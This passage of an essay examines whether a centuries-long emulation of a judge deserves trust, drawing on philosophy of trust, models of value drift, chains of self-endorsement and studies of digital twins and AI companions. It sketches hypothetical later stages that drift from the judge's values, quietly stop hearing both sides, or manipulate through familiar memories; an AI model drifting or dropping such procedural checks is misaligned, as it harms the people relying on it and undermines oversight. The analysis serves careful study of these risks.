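Even if the judge's promise binds the later stage, the river towns need to know whether it will keep the promise. They trusted the judge because she had ruled fairly for twenty years. The engineers might argue that her imitation deserves the same trust, in year 300 as much as on its first day. That can be a claim about how the later stage will behave or a claim about the towns' relationship with it, and the two claims need different support.

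### Trust and reliance

People rely on many things they don't trust, such as alarm clocks. Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), gave the example of Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down or betrayed them. Baier thought that trusting someone means depending on that person's goodwill. Someone who trusts accepts that the other person could harm them, but doesn't expect it.

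According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, Karen Jones at first kept goodwill in her account of trust but added an expectation that the other person will be moved by the thought that someone is counting on her. She later dropped goodwill, because defining it broadly enough to cover every case would make it include almost any good motive. On her newer view, a trustworthy person treats the fact that others are counting on her as a reason to do what they need.

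Katherine Hawley argued that to trust someone to do something is to believe that she has a commitment to do it, and to rely on her to keep it. A man may rely on his partner to cook every evening, but if she never committed to doing so, he has no grounds to feel betrayed when she stops. On this account, the trusted person's motives don't matter. Andrew Kirton objects that people sometimes trust others to break a commitment. His example is an enlisted sailor struggling in the water after his ship sank. The officers were already in lifeboats, so the sailor trusted his rescuers to ignore their duty to save officers first, and he felt betrayed when they followed it.

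The towns cannot simply transfer their trust from the judge to her imitation on any of these accounts. Baier's account requires the later stage to wish the towns well, and Jones's newer account requires it to care that they are counting on it. Hawley's requires a commitment, which the imitation could have accepted for itself or perhaps inherited. The towns could build such a relationship with the imitation, but it would be a new one, and if the later stage then cheated them, the betrayal would not be the judge's.

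An old friend of the judge would be in an odder position, because the emulation would remember every secret she had told the judge, even though she had told the emulation nothing. It could use those secrets to hurt her badly, and she never chose to give it that power.

Some philosophers regard trust as only a judgement that relying on someone carries little risk. Critics object that this leaves out betrayal, but it reasonably describes what the towns most need to know. Even a litigant who hates the judge can predict that she will give him a fair hearing.

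### The transfer argument

As a prediction, the case for trusting the later stage has four premises:

1. The judge's record shows that she has certain dispositions, such as a settled habit of hearing both sides before she decides.
2. The imitation starts with those dispositions.
3. The later stage still has them.
4. In the later stage's situation, those dispositions would lead to fair decisions.

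If all four are true, the later stage will probably decide fairly.

Twenty good years support the first premise less than they seem to. A judge who cares about fairness and one who fears the appeal court could have the same record, but an imitation that nobody can overrule would no longer have that fear as a reason to rule fairly. The second premise depends on how faithful the copy is. An imitator that learns from a judge's rulings is at a particular disadvantage, because a ruling seldom shows whether the judge cared about the losing party or only about her own reputation.

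Baier's account of trust helps with the fourth premise. She treated trust as a three-part relation in which A trusts B with some valued thing C. B usually has some discretion about how to look after C, and can fail by taking on too much. Her example is a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better purple and starts painting it. The babysitter's goodwill doesn't make this trustworthy. The judge's record shows that people could trust her with lawsuits, but it hardly covers a later stage that set out to redesign the towns' government, even if it sincerely meant to benefit them.

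Fading connectedness matters to the third premise, but that premise can hold even if most of the judge's psychological links fade. The later stage could forget her childhood and every case she heard, and lose her taste in music, as long as it kept the dispositions that made her fair.

No premise mentions identity either. Suppose two later stages had exactly the same dispositions, and a philosopher proved that one was the judge and the other was not. A litigant who wanted a fair hearing would have no reason to prefer either. In ordinary life, identity is useful evidence of how someone will behave, but only because dispositions usually persist, and whether they persist over 300 years is in doubt.

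The later stage's *belief* about its identity could still affect its conduct. If it thinks it is the judge, it may feel ashamed to break her promises. But that belief is one more psychological fact about it, and would have the same effect if it were false.

### When the dispositions may be gone

Let r be the probability that the later stage still has the relevant dispositions. Suppose that a mind with them decides fairly 95 percent of the time, and that a mind without them does so 50 percent of the time. The second figure is the *base rate*, meaning what one would expect of such a mind without assuming that it is still like the judge. The chance of a fair decision is then

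P(fair) = r × 0.95 + (1 − r) × 0.5

If r is 0.1, this is 0.095 + 0.45 = 0.545. So when the dispositions have probably gone, the chance of a fair decision falls almost to the base rate. The judge's good record would then give the towns very little reason to expect fairness, but that would not be a reason to expect cheating. Philosophers of trust similarly distinguish distrusting someone from merely not trusting her. Most people, for example, neither trust nor distrust a stranger they have just met.

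The 50 percent figure is invented. This table shows how much it matters:

| Chance that the dispositions survive (r) | Fair decisions if the base rate is 20% | If it is 50% | If it is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 90% | 87.5% | 90.5% | 93.5% |
| 50% | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87.5% |
| 10% | 27.5% | 54.5% | 81.5% |
| 0% | 20% | 50% | 80% |

When r is high, the towns hardly need to know the base rate. When r is 10 percent, it decides almost everything.

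The size of r depends on the judge's values, not on her total connectedness to the later stage. In the illustrative model of fading links, one-eighth of her core values remain after 300 years. If her fairness depended on a single value, and each value was equally likely to last, r would be 12.5 percent and the chance of a fair decision about 56 percent. If her fairness required three values, each surviving independently of the others, r would be only 0.2 percent. If any one of the three was enough, r would be 33 percent. People who want to trust the later stage therefore need to know which values led the judge to act well, and whether she had more than one reason to be fair.

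The average also doesn't show how widely the results could vary. Suppose r is 90 percent and the later stage decides 1,000 claims. The formula gives an average of 95 unfair decisions, the same as for an ordinary judge who is fair 90.5 percent of the time. But while the ordinary judge would make about 95 unfair decisions in any run of 1,000, the later stage would probably make about 50, with a one-in-ten chance of making about 500. Its errors would cluster because they would have the same cause.

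### What could the base rate be?

When a claim has two possible outcomes, half is a natural guess for how often a mind with no concern for fairness would pick the right one, since a coin toss would do as well. Half is too high for a question like how to divide a river among ten towns, which has far more unfair answers than fair ones. Such a mind would need some other reason to choose a fair answer.

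It might have such a reason. If the later stage had lost the judge's particular convictions but kept an ordinary lawyer's training and decency, it might do as well as her average colleague, whose decisions may be fair much more than half the time. Baier points out that we trust strangers in lonely library stacks not to harm us, usually with good results. But those strangers are living human beings, and their behaviour is weak evidence of how a mind far older than any of them would behave.

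The base rate also depends on how the dispositions were lost. If a software fault slowly wore them away, the imitation might be erratic but not hostile. If one of the towns had spent decades finding arguments that worked on the imitation, its decisions could be much worse than coin flips, because the bad ones would all favour that town. And if the imitation gave up one of the judge's convictions because it had discovered that the conviction was mistaken, it might now be fairer than she was.

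In that last case the base rate could exceed 95 percent, and the towns would be better off if the old dispositions had gone. This depends on what counts as a good decision. A later stage with different values will almost always do worse if the standard is what the judge would have decided, but it could do better if the standard is fairness. The proposals for long deliberation rely on that possibility, but the judge's record cannot show that it has happened, because the record is evidence only about her own dispositions.

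### Memories without values, and values without memories

Memories and values can each survive without the other, so there are four possible later stages. The table is based on the 95 and 50 percent figures above and on the assumption that memories don't affect fairness.

| | Values kept | Values lost |
|---|---|---|
| **Memories kept** | Fair about 95% of the time, and recognisable as the judge | Fair about 50% of the time, but easy to mistake for the judge |
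| **Memories lost** | Fair about 95% of the time, but hard to recognise | Fair about 50% of the time, and plainly a stranger |

The later stage that kept the judge's values but none of her memories would disappoint her friends. It might also be less competent at first, since some of her skill came from remembering how particular witnesses had fooled her. But it could read the case files and would want to, so litigants would have little to fear from it.

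The reverse case, a later stage with her memories but not her values, is the most dangerous. It would know which arguments had persuaded her, who trusted her, and what she would have said in almost any situation. It could answer every question about her past and write an opinion in her style that she would never have signed. A stage that had lost both her memories and her values would be no fairer, but people would have less reason to trust it.

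### What makes someone seem like the same person?

People might be safe from this danger if they noticed lost values more readily than lost memories. In *The essential moral self*, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) tested which changes people consider most important to identity. In their first study, 148 Americans each read one of five versions of a story about Jim, who receives a partial brain transplant after a car accident. Depending on the version, Jim either comes through unchanged or loses one mental capacity. Participants then rated their agreement that the patient was still Jim, from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree).

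The average was 2.3 when nothing had changed and 2.7 when he could no longer recognise objects. It rose to 3.7 both when he had lost his memories and when he had lost all his desires. It was highest, at 4.8, when he had lost his moral conscience. Since 4 was neutral, even an average of 4.8 shows only mild disagreement.

Another of their studies is closer to the judge's case. They asked 79 people to imagine seeing a friend for the first time in forty years and to rate, from 0 to 100 percent, how much various changes would alter the friend's true self. Moral changes averaged 62 percent, personality changes 45 and memory changes 36. Every moral change on the list, for better or worse, scored higher than every other kind. In a third study, participants guessed which of two traits was more likely to survive reincarnation, and they chose trustworthiness in 83 percent of its pairings with non-moral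 traits.

Strohminger and Nichols suggest that moral traits dominate judgements of identity because people keep track of one another largely to find good partners for cooperation. If so, "he's not the same person any more" may partly mean "I couldn't rely on him now". The towns' sense that the later stage is still the judge would then partly be a judgement that they can trust it, so they could not use that sense as separate support for trusting it.

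In *Essential moral self remains unchallenged* (2025), Feldman and Wong reported a successful replication of the work and compared morality with ideology and religion. Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom had raised a more basic objection in 2018. They argued that such experiments measure similarity, not numerical identity, since presumably nobody thinks that Jim has literally become someone else.

Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu (2020), in *The moral self and moral duties*, tried to answer this by also asking about duties. Their 290 participants imagined that a mad scientist had swapped the brains of a stranger and someone they loved. In one version, both patients then lost their memories, and in another, both lost their consciences. There was only enough medicine to save one. When the patients had lost their consciences, 23 percent of participants would have saved neither, compared with 5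 percent when they had lost their memories. After the loss of conscience, participants were also most likely to say that neither patient was the person they loved.

A second study, with 288 participants, asked whom they would take home and care for. This time, the kind of loss made no significant difference to judgements of identity, and Everett and his colleagues could not explain why. In both studies, however, participants expected the patient's behaviour to change more after a loss of conscience than after a loss of memory. Their predictions depended on values even when their judgements about identity did not, which is how people should reason if the transfer argument is right.

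These experiments still give the towns little protection, because the experimenters told participants exactly what had changed. Nobody will tell the towns that the later stage has lost its conscience, so they will have to work it out from how that stage acts and presents itself.

People may also overlook changes that they like. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that people regard a morally good change in someone as closer to that person's "true self" than a bad one. Lee and Feldman (2025) confirmed this, though *Value Judgments and the True Self*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, gives a smaller effect on one of the main measures (0.20 against the original 0.39). According to PCI Registered Reports, a peer-review platform, the replication also found that people saw a change as closer to the true self when it brought someone nearer to their own moral and political views. If the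 later stage drifted towards upstream interests, the upstream towns might well decide that the change showed the judge's true character.

### Familiar voices and changed machines

Users of AI companions already have to decide whether a changed system is still the one they knew. In February 2023, after an order from Italy's data protection authority, the company behind Replika removed erotic role play from the chatbot. Companions that used to join in now replied, "let's change the subject". Some users said they were heartbroken, and within about two months the company let longer-standing users go back to the earlier version.

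De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, found that users reacted to the update in ways typical of losing a partner, including mourning. They proposed that users grieved because they felt they had lost their original companion. In their theory, people can trust a companion that seems to stay the same because they feel they know who it is and how it will react. The users they studied came from online Replika communities and were not meant to represent the public.

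When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, users protested under the slogan #keep4o, and OpenAI temporarily restored the old model for paying customers. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) describes users who thought of GPT-4o as a unique individual with a soul and valued its "continuity" and "trust" as well as its answers. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), trust and relational continuity were the largest category of reasons for keeping the model, making up about 23 percent of the reasons coded.

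Many complaints were about manner. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), users called the newer models "cold" and "robotic", though no published study had yet measured whether they were right. It might be reasonable to want warmth from a companion, but warmth would be a poor guide to whether the later stage of a judge can be trusted. After three centuries of legal philosophy, she might be perfectly fair and sound very cold, or she could be unfair and still have her warmth, her jokes and her habit of asking after people's children.

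Ru (2026), in *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships*, offers a theory of how users might make these judgements about robots. Users would draw on the robot's body and voice, its usual character and behaviour, and their history with it. Some cues would count for more than others, and a strong cue of one kind could make up for a change in another. Ru presents these ideas as conjectures to test, and recommends that designers protect the cues that matter most to users' sense of continuity.

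That advice is kind when the imitation is a companion, but it could be harmful when the imitation has power over other people, because voice and shared history are much easier to preserve than values. If Ru is right that cues can compensate for one another, a familiar voice might lead people to overlook a change of values that would otherwise have worried them.

Labels can mislead in the same way. Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026), in *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor*, object to calling a language model someone's "digital twin". Engineers use the term for a model of a physical system, such as a turbine, that sensors keep up to date and whose accuracy they can measure. Annoni and his colleagues argue that the term gives personalised chatbots scientific credibility they haven't earned, and so encourages misplaced trust. Their argument is conceptual, not experimental,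 but it applies even more strongly to a long-running imitation. Unless someone kept correcting the imitation against the living judge, it would stop being a twin in the engineers' sense on the day the judge was copied, and people couldn't tell from the name how far it had drifted.

Karpus and Strasser report that Dennett set limits on the replica made from his writings: his colleagues agreed to give no outsiders access to it and not to let it outlive him. They deleted it after he died in 2024. A judge who wanted her imitation to think for centuries could not ask for it to be deleted at her death, but she could require it to stop using her name after, say, its first fifty subjective years. People who dealt with it after that would know that her reputation was no longer a reason to trust it.

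## Does it help if each stage approves of the next?

If a judge makes her imitation stop using her name after fifty years, she is treating its changes as a reason to trust it less. But the engineers let it think for centuries because they wanted it to change. If 300 years of moral philosophy left all her convictions unchanged, the towns could have asked the judge herself at the start, without running the imitation.

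### The case for trusting a changed mind

When the judge was a 25-year-old prosecutor, she hid a witness's statement. At 50 she already has little in common with that prosecutor, which is partly why the towns trust her. Anyone who trusted only people who closely resembled her at 25 would have had to reject her.

Reflection can also correct mistakes that a person would be glad to lose. Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* describes a man who knows that a donation would save several lives but is about to spend the money on a grand piano. If he imagined those lives more vividly, he would donate. Another example is a woman who is passionate about a cause only because she wants to impress a friend, and who would drop it if she realised this. In such cases it seems sensible to defer to the better-informed version of the person.

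An imitation that ran for 300 years could correct many more mistakes than anyone can in a lifetime, and it might end up fairer than the judge. But a stage that had gone badly wrong might also describe its history as one of correcting mistakes and becoming fairer.

### Small steps

In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Christiano suggested a way to keep such changes under control. He thought the opinion of an idealized version of oneself was a useful guide to what is good, but not a definition of it. Since many bad procedures would lead people to approve of the results, he hoped to proceed by "little baby steps", with people at each step approving the next. The first step might only remove the risk of extinction or destructive conflict, so that people could think in peace and choose the second step better than we can.

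The judge's imitation could follow the same plan. On the first day it might run a trial copy of itself for a subjective year, question the copy, and continue from it only if it approved of what the copy had become. Each new stage would do the same for the next subjective year. The whole run would be a chain of 300 *endorsements*, where an endorsement is one stage's considered approval of another stage's values or judgement.

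Christiano expected the simple version of his idea to lose its value after a few steps, once people had fixed the most obvious problems, leaving the hard questions about which kinds of reflection are best. He also thought that even the easy steps involved value judgements, because a person has conflicting desires and different procedures would strengthen different ones. Carlsmith agreed that baby steps were reasonable to defer to.

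### Three hundred approvals

Let p be the chance that a trustworthy stage, when it endorses a successor, has picked one that is trustworthy too. If p is the same every year, the chance that trustworthiness survives all n steps is pⁿ. For 300 yearly steps:

| Chance that one step preserves trustworthiness | Chance that all 300 do |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 5% |
| 0.999 | 74% |
| 0.99965 | 90% |
| 0.9999 | 97% |

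Few people judge character correctly 99 times out of 100, and even at that accuracy the chain of endorsements would nearly always fail. For the imitation to have a 90 percent chance of success, at most about one endorsement in 2,850 could be bad. To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate was that low, engineers would have to observe about 8,500 independent steps without a failure.

Shorter steps help only if smaller changes are so much easier to judge that the risk per step falls faster than the step's length. Monthly endorsements would make a chain of 3,600 links, and if each month carried a twelfth of a year's risk, the total risk would hardly change. If a monthly step were instead 144 times less risky than a yearly one, a chain with a 5 percent chance of success in yearly steps would have a 78 percent chance in monthly ones. But small changes are also harder to notice, which was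 the problem with Christiano's hourly reports.

A chain of endorsements also doesn't imply that the first stage would endorse the last. Suppose the imitation decides in year 60 that written arguments are enough when both towns agree on the facts. In year 140 it starts writing the arguments itself, because it can predict them almost perfectly, and asks the towns only to check them. By year 230 the towns have found no errors for decades, so it stops asking. Each stage might sensibly approve of the next change, but the judge, who promised never to decide a claim without hearing both sides, would be appalled.

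### When the errors are connected

The calculation assumes that each step carries the same risk, regardless of how the earlier steps went. That assumption is probably wrong, because the same mind makes every judgement and may keep making the same mistake.

Connected errors can make the chain more likely to survive. Suppose there is an even chance that the judge's way of reflecting never goes wrong, and an even chance that it goes wrong 2 percent of the time. The first step still has a 99 percent chance of success, but the chance that all 300 succeed is about 50 percent, compared with 5 percent if the errors were independent. If the judge's way of reflecting is flawed, though, the chain has only about one chance in 400 of surviving, and a second copy of the judge reviewing each step would share the flaw.

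The calculation also assumes that a stage that goes wrong never recovers. Suppose instead that a trustworthy stage has a 1 percent chance each year of going wrong, and an untrustworthy one has a 5 percent chance of correcting itself. The probability that the stage in year 300 is trustworthy is about 83 percent. If the chance of correction is 9 percent, that probability rises to 90 percent; if it is 0.1 percent, the probability falls to 12 percent. Even at 9 percent, the average bad spell would last eleven years. Such spells might not matter if the towns wanted a single answer at the end, but they would matter a great deal if the imitation were deciding claims throughout.

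Endorsement helps a good stage keep its values, but it could also preserve bad values and make recovery less likely. A stage that has stopped caring about fairness will look for a successor that doesn't care either, and may reject a trial copy that has started to worry about hearings again.

### Looking back and looking ahead

Wyeth defends value change partly by arguing that people usually endorse it. A sceptical commenter on *Alignment as uploading with more steps* guessed that about 70 percent of this approval comes from people valuing whatever they value now, and another 20 percent from a habit of justifying past decisions. He thought only the remaining 10 percent was the kind of consistency that would count, where the earlier self would also have said that the later values were better.

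The percentages are only a guess, but psychologists have found a similar bias. Wilson and Ross (2001), in *From chump to champ*, found that people are more critical of their distant past selves than of their present ones, even when ratings made at the time show no improvement. People also believe that they have improved more than their siblings and acquaintances over the same period. A later stage that saw its own 300 years of change as progress would be judging itself as people ordinarily do.

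Asking the earlier stage avoids this bias but introduces another. Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017), in *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, asked 155 college students to rate their personalities and values, predict their ratings a year later, and then rate themselves again after that year. They did the same over four months with 203 students about to graduate. Both groups underestimated how much they would change and mostly failed to foresee changes for the worse. In the first group, students whose personality scores fell had predicted a rise of about 4 points out of 100, but their scores dropped by an average of 12.

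Some of that gap is probably noise, because sorting people by how much their scores fell picks out many who were merely having a bad day at the second test. When the students looked back, they also underestimated how much they had changed, but on average they were about right on whether they had improved. This is more encouraging than Wilson and Ross's result, although a year is a short time to look back on. If the imitation has the students' optimism, it should judge a trial copy that has lived through the next year rather than rely on a prediction of what it will become.

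Being able to give reasons for a new view is weak evidence that those reasons produced it. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with twelve moral statements. A trick clipboard then swapped two of the statements for their opposites and left the ratings in place. When the experimenters asked participants to explain their answers, 69 percent accepted at least one reversed answer as their own, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had just said. Even among answers with the most extreme ratings, nearly a third of the reversals went unnoticed.

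Opinions given in a park survey are much shallower than a judge's commitment to fair hearings. Still, if a software fault reversed one of the imitation's convictions overnight, the next stage might defend the new conviction very persuasively and say it had always held it.

### Many idealized selves, and none in charge

Carlsmith's main argument concerns what he calls *idealizing subjectivism*, the theory that something is valuable relative to a person if, and because, she would value it after some idealization procedure, such as learning all the relevant facts and thinking them over. This had been roughly his best guess about ethics, but he came to doubt that it could provide an authoritative standard, because somebody has to choose the procedure.

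For a robot with its goal written in a separate part of its program, the choice would be easy. Engineers could give the robot more knowledge and intelligence and leave the goal alone. But human values are tangled up with beliefs, habits and ways of thinking, so nobody can hold a person's values fixed while improving everything else. Carlsmith considers three ways to choose a procedure and finds problems with each:

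- *Choose one that is best for anybody.* Full information is the most promising candidate, but the result may depend on the order in which a person learns things. Facts also don't tell her how to resolve a conflict between two things she wants for their own sake.
- *Choose the one she favours now.* She may be as torn about how to reflect as about anything else. This option also treats her present views on reflection as infallible, when they could be mistaken too.
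- *Choose the one she would favour after idealization.* This is circular, and many bad procedures would pass. Somebody brainwashed into caring only about paperclips might be very grateful for the brainwashing. As Carlsmith puts it, "Self-ratification is too cheap."

Adding more checks doesn't solve the problem. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself thinking for a thousand years and never taking a step that another ten copies would reject after a thousand years of their own. He then asks why not use a hundred copies, or a billion years, or add another group to check the second ten.

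The first of these problems alone shows the limits of endorsement. Suppose engineers start two emulations from the same scan of the judge and give them the same library in different orders. Both endorse every step they take. In year 300, one concludes that upstream towns own the water that rises on their land, and the other that nobody can own a river. Both have an unbroken chain of endorsements back to the judge, so the towns cannot use the chains to decide which one to follow.

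Carlsmith's argument assumes that there is no truth about value independent of what people would care about. Someone who believes in such a truth can say that at least one of the emulations has made a mistake. But she would still need something other than endorsement to find out which.

Carlsmith considers two replies to his argument. Different procedures might produce roughly the same results, and even if they don't, their results may still overlap a good deal. For example, hardly any plausible idealized version of him would want to spend its life eating bricks. Similarly, the two emulations might agree that nobody should poison the river, and the towns could reasonably give more weight to the points both emulations agreed on.

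He suggests treating idealized selves as advisers. He imagines a civilization founded by copies of himself, which explores every idea it can and then reports what it values. At first he would be strongly inclined to defer to it. As it became more alien, he would lose confidence, and deciding whether to follow it would feel more like choosing what to value than discovering what he valued.

### Distance

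Long before Carlsmith's essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky had proposed a rough measure of how alien such an adviser had become. In the plan that Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, described, an AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. He used *distance* for how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now, and how firm the steps were that led to it:

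- At a short distance, she would readily agree once someone explained it.
- At a medium distance, she would need long education and argument, after which it would seem obvious.
- At a long distance, she would find it incomprehensible.

A later stage's distance from the judge is different from its loss of connectedness to her. It could have forgotten every trial and still reach conclusions she would accept in five minutes, or it could remember them all and have moved beyond anything she could understand.

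Yudkowsky wanted positive instructions from our future selves to weaken with distance much faster than warnings. He imagined an 80 percent chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot grasp. That would be a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop people destroying existing cheesecakes. If the AI found people's wishes too chaotic to extrapolate, it was to stop and ask for help, or shut down, rather than guess.

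According to LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky considered the plan obsolete almost as soon as he had published it. But other people can still use his rule about distance. It would let a later stage with incomprehensible reasons stop the towns from building a dam, but not order them to build one. The rule works best when doing nothing is safe. In a drought, though, refusing water to one town leaves more for the others, so a later stage that could only say no might still decide which towns got water.

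### A person sped up a hundred times

Alignment researchers have argued about whether a human mind would stay safe through this much reflection. In late 2022, Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the risks of AI, and the researcher Nate Soares discussed why it might be dangerous to train an AI to do important scientific work. A commenter on their summary, *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, proposed a starker case in which, by emulation or by magic, the AI was simply a person whose thinking ran 100 times faster.

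Karnofsky thought that he and Soares would both call this safe, though much less realistic in the near term than training an AI with something like today's methods. Another participant was less sure, because a sped-up person could reflect a great deal and, with enough speed, might become superintelligent compared with everyone else.

A third participant doubted that humans are "aligned under reflection". There are many ways to reflect, and someone who takes a few bad steps has no particular way to correct them. People also start with partly incoherent values, and he suspected that reflecting on these could go very wrong very quickly. He pointed out that being human had not stopped some real people from reasoning their way to extreme conclusions.

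Karnofsky answered that this resembled the worry that, after many generations of reflection, human values will have changed so much that the future will be almost worthless. He saw some validity in that worry, but he thought that a large group of emulations controlling the future would be comparable to future humans controlling it, and that a misaligned AI would probably diverge from us much more drastically. Someone else in the thread replied that moral questions may have infinitely many valid answers, so where reflection ends depends on where it starts, and nothing guarantees that a person who reflects will end up respecting anybody else's values.

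Karnofsky's comparison is a fair challenge to anyone who would trust their great-grandchildren but not an emulation. The towns will have new judges in 300 years whatever they do, and those judges will not share all of today's convictions. But the comparison is much weaker for a single imitation than for the large group he described. Over three centuries, humans go through about twelve generations, each with many people who disagree with one another, and old people with strange ideas eventually die. A single imitation would have none of these checks. If it ran at 100 times human speed, its neighbours would also have only three years to notice a problem.

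### Growth or replacement

If change alone doesn't make a later stage untrustworthy, the towns need a way to tell whether a judge has grown or has gradually been replaced by something else. They could look at the later stage's values, ask whether the judge would have approved of them beforehand, or ask whether the values changed in response to reasons.

When people decide whether someone is still the same person, they tend to look at the values that person ends up with. Tobia (2015), in *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, gave 140 people a story based on a railway worker who survived an iron rod through his brain in 1848. In one version a kind man became cruel, and in the other a cruel man became kind. On a scale from 1 (the same person) to 7 (a different person), the average rating was 3.26 when he got worse and 2.61 when he got better.

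Tobia then tested Parfit's Russian nobleman. A second group of 140 participants read either the original story or a reversed one, in which the young man opposes socialism and later wants to give his land away. The average response was 3.63 for the original and 2.85 for the reversed version. Participants were more willing to regard the older man as the same person, and to let him release his wife from her promise, when he had become more generous.

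No average in either experiment passed the midpoint of 4, so people mostly leaned towards saying that the man was still the same person. Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues repeated the Gage experiment with 301 participants in *One—But Not the Same* and found nearly the same difference. But when they asked how many people the story described, not counting the doctors and two commentators, 92 or 93 percent of the participants included in the analysis said one, whether the man had improved or deteriorated. *Moral Goodness Is the Essence of Personal Identity*, by De Freitas, Cikara and colleagues (2018), rejects the view that judgements after a moral change merely reflect how different the person has become. But Schwenkler's results make it hard to believe that participants thought another man had literally replaced the first.

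Another experiment is more relevant to the towns because it tested what people would let a changed man do. In Tobia's *Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics*, a research volunteer called John has brain surgery that turns him from kind to cruel, or from cruel to kind. He then asks the researchers to destroy the data they collected about him earlier. Participants were more willing to treat the improved man as John and let him have the data destroyed than they were for the man who became cruel (2.77 against 3.80 on the same kind of scale). Jennifer Rowe, in a symposium on Tobia's paper, suggested that people might also be more willing to see the changed man as the same person if he consciously embraced the change. If so, a later stage could gain authority over the judge's affairs just by saying it was glad to have changed.

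The later stage's final values determine how it will treat the towns, so it makes sense to look at them. The towns could reasonably insist that it still care whether a losing party had a chance to speak. But if they demanded that it agree with their present values on everything, they could never learn anything from it, and waiting would have been pointless.

The judge's approval beforehand is a better safeguard against manipulation. Carlsmith imagines an altruist who learns that a novel, free of falsehoods and logical errors, would turn her into an egoist. She regards the book as brainwashing, though after reading it she would regard it as a revelation. If her earlier view counts, she can decline to read it. But at 25, as a young prosecutor, the judge might have thought her fifty-year-old self soft on criminals, and the same rule would then have counted against her becoming that person.

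If the change must be produced by reasons, she could still outgrow her ruthlessness, but reasons are hard to tell from persuasion. One test Carlsmith discusses is whether the same method could have convinced her of anything. A speaker who could have convinced her of the opposite view just as easily has not given her a good reason. But a person's love of their home town also fails this test, because they would have loved another town if they had grown up there, and few people consider that mind control. Some harmful ideas might also pass the test, because their particular content makes them persuasive.

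Yudkowsky's medium distance suggests a way to combine the last two tests. The judge would not have to approve of the later stage at first, but she would have to approve after hearing its reasons at her own pace, with capable people arguing the other side. She could then accept conclusions she could never have reached alone. But the combined test would also reject any true insight that a clever fifty-year-old could not follow even with years of help. That might be a serious loss in pure mathematics, but it seems a small one when sharing out a river, because the towns will have to live under the rules for generations and somebody ought to be able to explain the rules to them.

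## How could one check whether a later stage still deserves trust?

There is no emulation of a judge to test. But researchers have built crude learned imitators of thousands of living people and compared each one with its original. These comparisons are a good guide to what a check on the later stage should measure, partly because some early ones measured the wrong thing.

### How well do models reproduce particular people?

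For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They then gave a language model each transcript and asked it to answer as that person. On 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a standard American opinion survey, the model chose the person's own answer 69 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for random guessing.

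When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated only 81 percent of their answers, so the model could not be expected to get a perfect score. It was 85 percent as accurate at reproducing their answers as they were themselves. In a 2026 revision, Park and colleagues gave a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, survey answers as well as interviews. It matched people's answers about 73 percent of the time, while people matched their own about 80 percent of the time.

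For *Twin-2K-500* (2025), Toubia, Gui and colleagues asked 2,058 people 500 questions and later repeated 88 of them. People reproduced their earlier answers with 82 percent accuracy, on a measure that gives partial credit for near misses. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), digital twins built from the answers to the other questions reached 72 percent, or about 88 percent of the human figure.

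These scores look impressive until one asks how well a model would do if it knew nothing about the person. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, brought the same participants back for 19 new studies and compared several kinds of model:

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
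| Age, sex, politics and other demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The full record improved accuracy by barely more than one percentage point. It helped more with the correlation, which measures how well the model predicts who will give higher answers than others, but 0.197 is still low.

In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) subtracted the average answer to each question, which left only how each person differed from the average. In the Twin-2K-500 data, about 61 percent of the variation in these differences was stable when people answered again. The model's predictions accounted for about 5 percent of the variation, less than a tenth of the stable part. In all four datasets they examined, predicting the average answer for everybody beat the model.

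Extra training on people's answers did not solve the problem. In one dataset, it raised the spread of the model's answers from 63 to 93 percent of the spread in people's answers, but it made the model worse at predicting how a particular person would answer a particular question. In tests with personality questionnaires, *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) likewise found that a model can have a low average error without capturing the individual. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, though a limited one.

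A test of the judge's imitation should focus on cases where she and her colleagues would disagree, such as whether to believe a nervous witness. If an average colleague would decide 95 cases out of 100 as she would, an imitation could score 95 percent without having learned anything about her in particular. Any of Parfit's distinctive links that remain should show up in the cases where she and her colleagues differ.

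Participants in the study by Park and colleagues also played games in which they divided real money or decided whether to cooperate. Interviews and surveys did not help the model predict these choices, and none of the prompted models did better than guessing the average choice in each game. Park and his colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how they act on those values when incentives change. Similarly, an imitator trained on the judge's opinions might learn how she wrote about fairness but not what she did when fairness went against her interests.

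### Drift over hours

All these studies test a model that has not had time to change. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) compares personas built from what survey panel members said before 2023 with the same people's later answers. In that study the copy stays fixed while the person changes, which is the reverse of the judge's situation.

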